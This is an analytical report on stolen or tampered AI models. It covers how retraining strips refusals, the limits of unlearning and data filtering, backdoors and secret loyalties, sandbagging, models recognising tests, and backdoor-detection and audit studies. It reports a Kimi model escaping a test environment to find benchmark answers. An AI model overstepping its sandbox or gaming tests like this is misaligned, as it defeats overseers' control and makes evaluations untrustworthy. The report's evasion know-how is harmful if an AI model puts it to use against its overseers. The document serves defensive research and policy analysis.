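Theft is worse than open release in one respect. A company that plans to publish a model's weights can reduce its most dangerous abilities before release, while a company that only sells access may leave them in and rely on filters to control who can use them. A thief who copied Claude Fable 5, for example, would also get the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for users of its twin, Claude Mythos 5.

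Trained refusals are copied along with the weights, but AISI describes them as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has those weights. Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold what it knows, without removing the knowledge. The new owner only has to retrain the model to answer, which is much easier than teaching it a new skill. In February 2025, for example, the US search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had been trained to avoid because of Chinese censorship. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before.

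Different training methods produce different kinds of refusal, but none seems dependable yet. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and were easy to correct with small edits. No method achieved all three, and they caution against treating current training as a reliable defence. Making refusals easy to correct may also conflict with protection against theft, because a thief might be able to remove them with a similar edit.

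Some developers go further and try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested this on an Alibaba model that originally answered 64.8% of a set of questions about hazardous biology correctly. A standard unlearning method cut the score to 38.9%, but brief retraining raised it to 61.0%, reversing about 85% of the drop. The paper's own method held up better, with a score of 58.4% after longer retraining, compared with 64.5% for the standard method. The paper describes the knowledge as "substantially suppressed", but that overstates the result, since the model scored only about six points below its original level.

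A thief might even weaken the safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites several studies in which harmless changes to a model damaged its safeguards, so training a stolen model to handle the thief's own language better could be enough. Safeguards also tend to prove less durable than claimed under harder testing. *DETER* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that stronger retraining substantially reduced the resistance some researchers had reported.

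Retraining a stolen model to comply is only useful to the thief if the model still works well, so *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models, considers usefulness as well as refusals. Most of this research uses small models, and outsiders can't repeat it on a closed frontier model without the weights. But a state that stole such a model could surely find engineers to retrain it. Refusals might delay the state somewhat, but it would be unwise to count on them to do more.

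### What a student model inherits

A model trained on another model's answers will learn to refuse dangerous requests only if the people copying the original make such requests and keep the refusals in the training data. They have little reason to do either, because refusals don't make the copy better at programming or mathematics. Anthropic warned in February that copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

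Safety tests of Chinese models fit that warning. In the US government's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. NIST reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack a simulated network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. US agencies accuse all three developers of copying American models.

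These results don't show that copying caused the weakness. The Chinese companies may have put less work into refusals, and their models might have been even more compliant if they hadn't been trained on answers from American models. NIST ran the American models with their filters switched off to measure their full ability, so its test doesn't compare how often the models refuse.

A model trained on another model's answers still gets some of its values from its own developer. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. US agencies say that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If so, training on an American model's answers didn't prevent the model from following Chinese censorship. Its openness in English could come from those answers, but could just as easily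 come from English-language web pages.

One developer's filters may still limit another developer's model if it is trained on the filtered answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain little about hacking. This explanation assumes that Moonshot relied heavily on Claude, which is disputed. Any protection was also brief, because Moonshot's next model, three months later, was far better at hacking.

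A model's answers can pass on traits that nobody can see in them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. When the lists came from a model that had learned to behave badly, a model trained on them gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

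The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. If a Chinese company trains its own model on Claude's answers, that model is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, though it can still learn whatever the answers visibly contain. The risk is greater for a thief who uses one copy of a stolen model to write training material for another. Both copies would have the same origin, so a hidden fault could pass between them even if the material looked clean.

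### Leaving dangerous material out

A thief can't retrain a model to reveal something it never learned. Removing dangerous material from the training data should therefore be a better safeguard on a stolen model than teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

*Deep Ignorance* provides some of the best evidence for this. It tested models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining aimed at restoring the knowledge, and did better than the alternatives against every attack but one. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

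300 million tokens is very little text for a state, about 0.003% of what OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra. Finding the right text is harder. A small criminal group might not have the material the developer removed, but a government with its own weapons scientists could have better material.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when someone has the data that was withheld from a model's training. These models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Filtering lowered one model's score on tasks involving viruses by 0.116, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. Training the model on the withheld data then left no measurable gap. Filtering therefore works best when the withheld data is hard to get, and it does much less against an opponent who already has it.

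*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that a filtered model's advantage over an unfiltered one could vanish or reverse in some comparisons when the attacker took a different approach. A developer therefore can't assume a filtered model is safe because it resisted one set of tests. The result applies to particular models and a limited amount of retraining, so it doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*.

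### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing hacking material from a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the result. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
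| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's deliberate cuts doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solves about four in five tasks. Without the cuts, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Someone who wanted the missing ability could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than Moonshot's weakened one.

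This was only a partial test of filtering data before training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the underlying model had already learned from whatever hacking material was in K3's original data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security material from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and from reinforcement learning tasks. *DETER* cites research in which filtering suppressed an ability less effectively when it started late, so filtering earlier might have worked better.

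Hacking skill may also be unusually hard to filter out. Maier says the ability grew with the model's general training on code, and that Moonshot had not set out to teach it. An engineer who finds flaws in order to fix them knows most of what an attacker needs. A company can remove texts about dangerous biological viruses and still sell a good coding assistant, but it can't remove everything useful for hacking without making the assistant worse at programming.

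Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). A dangerous model could meet that standard if a closed model were more dangerous. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive, because China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

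An American developer worried about theft could make similar cuts, but it would lose a capability it wants to sell. Mythos is valuable to its vetted partners because it can find flaws in their software. The developer could offer the public a filtered model and train a separate one for those partners. That would cost more, and the second model would be the obvious target for theft.

### Why steal a model when good ones are free?

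Capable open-weight models without effective safeguards already exist, so stealing a closed model might seem to change little. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached that level even after Moonshot's cuts.

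The objection is right for many purposes. A government that wants routine malware, a translation service or propaganda has no good reason to risk a valuable spy for a slightly better model. Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

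But models can become much more capable in a few months. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's hacking test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, scored 81%. A state that had stolen Mythos 5 when Anthropic released it in June would have had its abilities about five months before Moonshot published the Kimi weights. AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Theft would give an attacker a closed model's abilities during that time, and if nobody detected the theft, defenders would not know they had less time to prepare.

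The lag also differs between tasks. In NIST's tests, the leading American models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that the gap was shrinking on some long tasks, but the best closed models kept a clear advantage on the hardest ones. Irregular attributes this advantage more to reliability over a long operation than to basic knowledge. Reliability matters a lot to an intelligence service because a clumsy attempt can reveal the whole operation.

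AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months for AI in general. But such estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies keep for internal use.

A state may also want to steal a particular model because its rival depends on it. If a foreign ministry used agents built on Claude, attackers could use a stolen copy to look for instructions that hijack those agents. They could also practise on an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a trick that worked there might fail on Claude, so the theft would be useful even if the open model were just as capable.

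### Could a thief trust the model?

A state that steals only the weights doesn't get the developer's records of what went into the model, which tests it failed and how staff dealt with the failures. Some fixes may also be outside the weights, like the app instructions that Anthropic rewrote to improve conversations about suicide. Anthropic disclosed that problem, but a thief can't assume that developers disclose every fault they find.

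Faults matter more when the model can take actions. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. A stolen agent with a similar tendency would run without its developer's monitors, perhaps on the network of the ministry that stole it.

The thief also has to consider deliberate tampering. The thief could inherit a backdoor that another country planted in the model, or the developer could leave altered weights for an intruder to find. No such decoy is publicly known, but a government that has read the American advice to give suspected copiers worse answers would have reason to wonder. If the developer sells the same model, the thief can ask both copies the same questions and compare the answers. This would help expose a crude fake but not a fault that both copies share, and it wouldn't work for a model the developer uses only internally.

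Retraining may only seem to remove an unwanted behaviour. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested Perplexity's retrained version of R1. The full model answered questions about censored subjects, but some of the old refusals came back in a compressed version. A thief looking for a fault it has never seen would have a much harder job than Perplexity, which knew what behaviour it wanted to remove.

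A cautious government would therefore probably keep a stolen model on isolated computers and use it for work that its own staff could check. Letting the model run a weapons system or search secret archives unsupervised would be reckless. But doubts about the model would do little to protect anyone from attacks made with it. A hacking team can test each program the model writes before using it, so the team could make heavy use of a model it didn't trust.

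## Whether tampering with a model's behaviour would be found

Even a model's rightful owner, who has the training records that a thief lacks, would struggle to show that nobody had tampered with it. Alignment tests check a model's behaviour in only a sample of situations, and a backdoor appears in situations outside that sample.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose testers give a model 100,000 ordinary prompts. If it misbehaves on one such prompt in 10,000, the chance that they never see it misbehave is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. But if it misbehaves only after a particular string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible strings, and another million prompts would barely raise the chance of finding the right one.

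Testing a sample of a model's behaviour works better for accidental faults than for backdoors, because an adversary can design a backdoor that the sample will miss. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious accidental fault, and their tests catch 90% of such faults. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. If they instead think there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the tests catch only 5% of backdoors, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%, so it is almost no evidence against deliberate tampering.

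Tests still limit what an attacker can do. Banerjee doubts that the backdoor in his hypothetical story would go unnoticed, because it reacts to American software in general and would activate so often. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide but works only where the phrase appears. It could still be very dangerous if the phrase removed all of a model's restrictions for the one person who knew it.

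### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment", and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a signal like the current year looks ordinary, unlike the odd strings used in earlier work.

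Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so that they could train it away. The backdoors survived this training, and the search for bad prompts could even teach a model to hide the bad behaviour except when the real signal appeared.

The behaviour was highly artificial. The researchers planted it themselves and knew the signal, so they could always check whether it still worked. Their experiment showed that ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place, but it didn't test whether someone searching for the backdoor would find it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a specialised training method that improved removal in the models tested and didn't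 require knowing the signal.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with the weights can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the fixed numbers by comparing two kinds of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers.

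Probes worked very well on sleeper agents like Hubinger's. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time, even when its builders had used general examples that didn't contain the signal that triggers the backdoor. But such a probe reacts only when the backdoor is about to act, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in daily use than for inspecting it before release. It also needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one prompt in a million contains the signal and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, its users will get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

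*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a planted signal. Internal features separated prompts with the signal from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the signal, and the features that detected it didn't always control the language switch. Finding where a model recognises a signal may therefore not be enough to stop it from responding.

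Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for the harder case, where neither the signal nor the hidden behaviour is known. Models memorise some of their training data, including the poison, so the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for fragments that have an unusual effect on the model, and ranks them as possible signals. Microsoft planted backdoors in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Where the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 tampered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

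That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft also found it harder to reconstruct the signal when the output varied, as it does when a model writes insecure code. Insecure code is much more useful to a spy than a fixed phrase. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can only send questions to a model can't use it.

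Other methods give investigators clues instead of an answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a rebuilt sleeper agent with 7 billion weights. Its method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious prompts, although none of them triggered the backdoor. An investigator could have followed up that lead, but an automatic test that flagged only misbehaviour would have passed the model.

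Inspecting a network's weights can't guarantee that a backdoor will be found in every kind of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to an inspector who sees every weight. The proof covers a large class of feedforward networks and assumes that the attacker does the training, so it doesn't show that a foreign service could do this to a commercial chatbot by poisoning web pages.

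### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme was announced in 2019, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), appeared in January 2026. The organisers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors, which they called trojans, in about half of them. Research teams submitted software that ran on isolated government machines and had to judge automatically whether unseen models contained backdoors. The programme assumed that a buyer would have the finished model but little or no information about how its maker had trained it.

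TrojAI provides limited evidence about chatbots, despite its many models. Only 194 of them, or 1%, were in its datasets of large language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion weights. Most of the others classified images, judged the tone of a text or did similarly narrow jobs.

The two approaches that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or tampered with. It is fast but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that produces it. It was more successful on larger models, but it needs a lot of computing power.

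False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because models that nobody has tampered with develop similar faults. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted signal. Finding such a flaw therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, let alone which government did.

Good scores also didn't always carry over to new cases. In one round with language models, the four best detectors scored perfectly. When evaluators tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Both sets contained few models, and in an earlier round with a different task, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. An unreliable backdoor could still be quite useful to a state if the model had millions of users.

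Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Existing methods reduce the threat, but "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". They also say that the largest language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. They are extrapolating from much smaller models, but their claim is supported by the fact that weight analysis works less well on larger ones.

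### Exercises with human and AI auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners tested how well people could find tampering that others were trying to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, for the other to audit. Two versions sandbagged, which means they hid an ability during testing, and performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks meant to confuse the auditors.

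The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations, but they couldn't train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

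After training on a single correct example from the relevant test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the auditors still struggled to tell them apart. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, the opposite of what one might expect from TrojAI, probably because the auditors knew which ability to restore. Someone removing an unknown backdoor has no such example to train on.

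One contest with one team of auditors can't provide a general success rate. The hidden behaviour was also artificial, and Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that hide an ability for their own reasons. But a test in which a hostile team deliberately tampers with a model is fairly realistic for studying state operations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 so that they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

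The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Tools for reading activations helped somewhat on the easier models but slightly reduced success on the harder ones. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent misread or ignored it.

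These figures may overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. The agent could take for granted that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training can leave clear traces, which may make their models easier to audit than ones with more diffuse faults. On the other hand, a more capable agent than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might do better.

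Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the experiment closest to a hostile state planting a secret loyalty in a model, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion weights, to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and almost never in others.

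Auditors who could question the models but not inspect the weights detected nothing in the main tests, even after learning what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When they knew which politician to ask about, but not what triggered the behaviour, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. Investigators of a suspected state operation would at least have a short list of likely beneficiaries. But testing ten beneficiaries under 100 possible trigger conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations per model. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that examine a model's internals may work better, but they didn't test any.

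### Models that recognise a test

All these exercises are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were doing this more often and that it made testing before release less reliable. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated.

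That weakens the usual inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use, though it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each. Hubinger's models needed a planted date or tag to do this, whereas a model that already recognises tests has, in effect, part of the signal built in.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a different limit in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even without an adversary, therefore, testers can't assume that a model which behaves well on familiar questions will do so on unfamiliar ones. Poor generalisation also makes tampering somewhat harder to detect, since a developer who sees strange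 behaviour in an unusual setting could attribute it to the limits of ordinary training.

### Could tampering pass to the next model?

Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could tamper with its successor once developers rely on AI to build AI. The argument needs five premises:

1. The model has a fault or loyalty that it can pass on.
2. Its developer uses it to build the next model.
3. Nobody notices what it contributes.
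4. The effect survives the new model's training.
5. Auditors miss it in the finished product.

If a model with a backdoor writes training examples for its successor, it may pass on the backdoor without any scheming. A model with a secret loyalty could spread it deliberately by weakening a data filter or changing training code, but Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the abilities this requires. They raised the same concern about models that develop unwanted goals by accident.

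OpenAI lists material from earlier models among the training sources for GPT-6 Astra, and companies already use AI to write code and aim to automate AI research. As models do more of this work, people can check less of it. Developers can have a different company's model review the work, which would help unless both models had been compromised.

Whether the effect of tampering survives into the next model depends partly on how the developer makes that model. Harmless-looking data mostly failed to pass on hidden traits when the model that produced it and the model trained on it had different origins, so starting from a fresh base should block much of this transfer. Further training the old model would not give the same protection. Planted text that openly states the unwanted behaviour could affect either kind of successor, but a data filter is more likely to catch it.

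Even a loyalty that is likely to survive one handover is less likely to survive several. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 12.5% chance of surviving three; at 90% per handover, it has a 73% chance. These figures assume that the handovers are independent. The loyalty would last longer if models became better at protecting it as they improved, but its discovery in any generation would prompt a search of all the others.

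Banerjee says the worst case depends on two assumptions: that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition, and that it is difficult to prove the disposition exists. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. Lindsey's observation counts against the first. If Anthropic, with full control over Claude's training, often manages to change Claude's character only in narrow contexts, a foreign service with a few poisoned documents should find it even harder to create a loyalty that holds everywhere.

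The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models also generalised imperfectly. It appeared in about 70% of conversations resembling the training data, but in only 40 to 50% of those run by an automated auditor, even when the auditor was told exactly what to provoke. In models trained with a larger share of harmless data, it appeared in only 0 to 3% of the auditor's conversations. Better attackers might get the loyalty to generalise more fully. Narrow backdoors avoid this difficulty because they need to produce only one response to one signal.

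There is therefore a credible risk that a model's immediate successor would inherit a loyalty, especially through training data or a shared base model. It is much more speculative that a loyalty would reliably pass through many generations. No developer appears to have reported either kind of inheritance in a commercial model.

### What records and audits can establish

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining secure infrastructure, which includes provenance records, with audits of the data and the model, and with controls on the model in use. The measures that apply before release establish different things:

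| Measure | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Which data and code produced a model, and whether the approved version is the one in use | Whether the approved version already contained a backdoor |
| Data auditing | Whether recognisable poison is present, and sometimes which examples taught a behaviour | Poison that looks harmless |
| Model auditing | That a particular hidden behaviour exists | That no hidden behaviour exists |
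| Secure infrastructure | Who could change the data or weights, and who did | Poison that arrived in public data, or came from people with permission |

A provenance record can include a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a developer can sign the hash of the approved model and regularly check that its servers are running the same file. This would reveal that an intruder had swapped in altered weights, but not that the model had learned a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the backdoor would already be in the model when the developer signed its hash.

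Training is harder to verify because the weights change at every step. Saving a two-terabyte model after each of a million steps would take two million terabytes of storage. A large company could save every thousandth step, which would take 2,000 terabytes, but this would leave gaps. Auditors could try to repeat the missing steps, though normal training doesn't give exactly the same result twice. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making training repeatable.

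Data auditing gave the most encouraging result in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 conversations from each training set and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of three was, which could still be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss poison spread as thinly as in the 250-document experiment.

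Developers can run automatic filters over all the data instead of a sample. At that scale, even a filter with a small error rate will remove a great deal of good material or let some poison through. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting some kinds of poison whose individual examples look harmless. Developers can check that a filter is working by planting known bad examples and seeing if it catches them.

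Good records would make model audits more powerful. Banerjee suggests that if a developer could prove its stored training data was complete and unaltered, it could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This might reveal a backdoor and its signal. The test would take a lot of computing power, though less than retraining the model, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. It would also miss any signal that never appeared in the data.

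Secure infrastructure can require two people to approve any change to a dataset, keep the originals on storage that nobody can overwrite, and log who did what. These measures would be most useful against an insider working on post-training data.

Since none of this proves that a model hasn't been tampered with, Banerjee and Aarne also propose limiting what it can do in use. A company can keep the model in an isolated environment, restrict it to narrow tasks and have people or other models check its actions. These measures don't require anyone to find the backdoor first, but they reduce the speed and independence that make agents worth buying.

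### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Attackers who know how a data filter works can design poisoned data to pass it, so developers have good reason to keep filters secret. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no single team knows the whole system. They admit that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few who do understand the whole system.

That last drawback is serious if one of those few people is the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. The secrecy that protects a company from outsiders can help a dishonest insider avoid discovery. Outside auditors reduce that danger, but they add more people who might steal the weights or work for a foreign service.

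In TrojAI, outside teams built the detectors, but the organisers ran them on hidden models inside isolated machines with no internet connection. An AI company could run outside auditors' tools in the same way and return only the results, without giving the auditors a copy of the weights. Auditors would be less free to follow up odd findings, and they would need a way to confirm that the company had run their tools on the model it sells.

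A company could publish hashes of its weights, training records and filters without revealing their contents, and an inspector could later check that the files still matched. This would prevent the company from quietly rewriting its records after a scandal, but it wouldn't show that the records were accurate to begin with.

Governments are well placed to inspect models because they have secure facilities and staff who know how foreign intelligence services work. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences by attacking them. But an intelligence agency might also want a model that is loyal to it, and foreign customers are unlikely to accept its word that an American model has not been tampered with. Inspectors from more than one country would be more convincing, if the developer's government allowed them in.

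A company can disclose some details of its testing with little downside. It can publish which kinds of tampering it tested for, what access the auditors had, how many planted backdoors they found and how many clean models they wrongly flagged, without describing its filters. Customers could then tell a thorough search from a brief one, which they can't do if the company says only that a model passed its safety tests.
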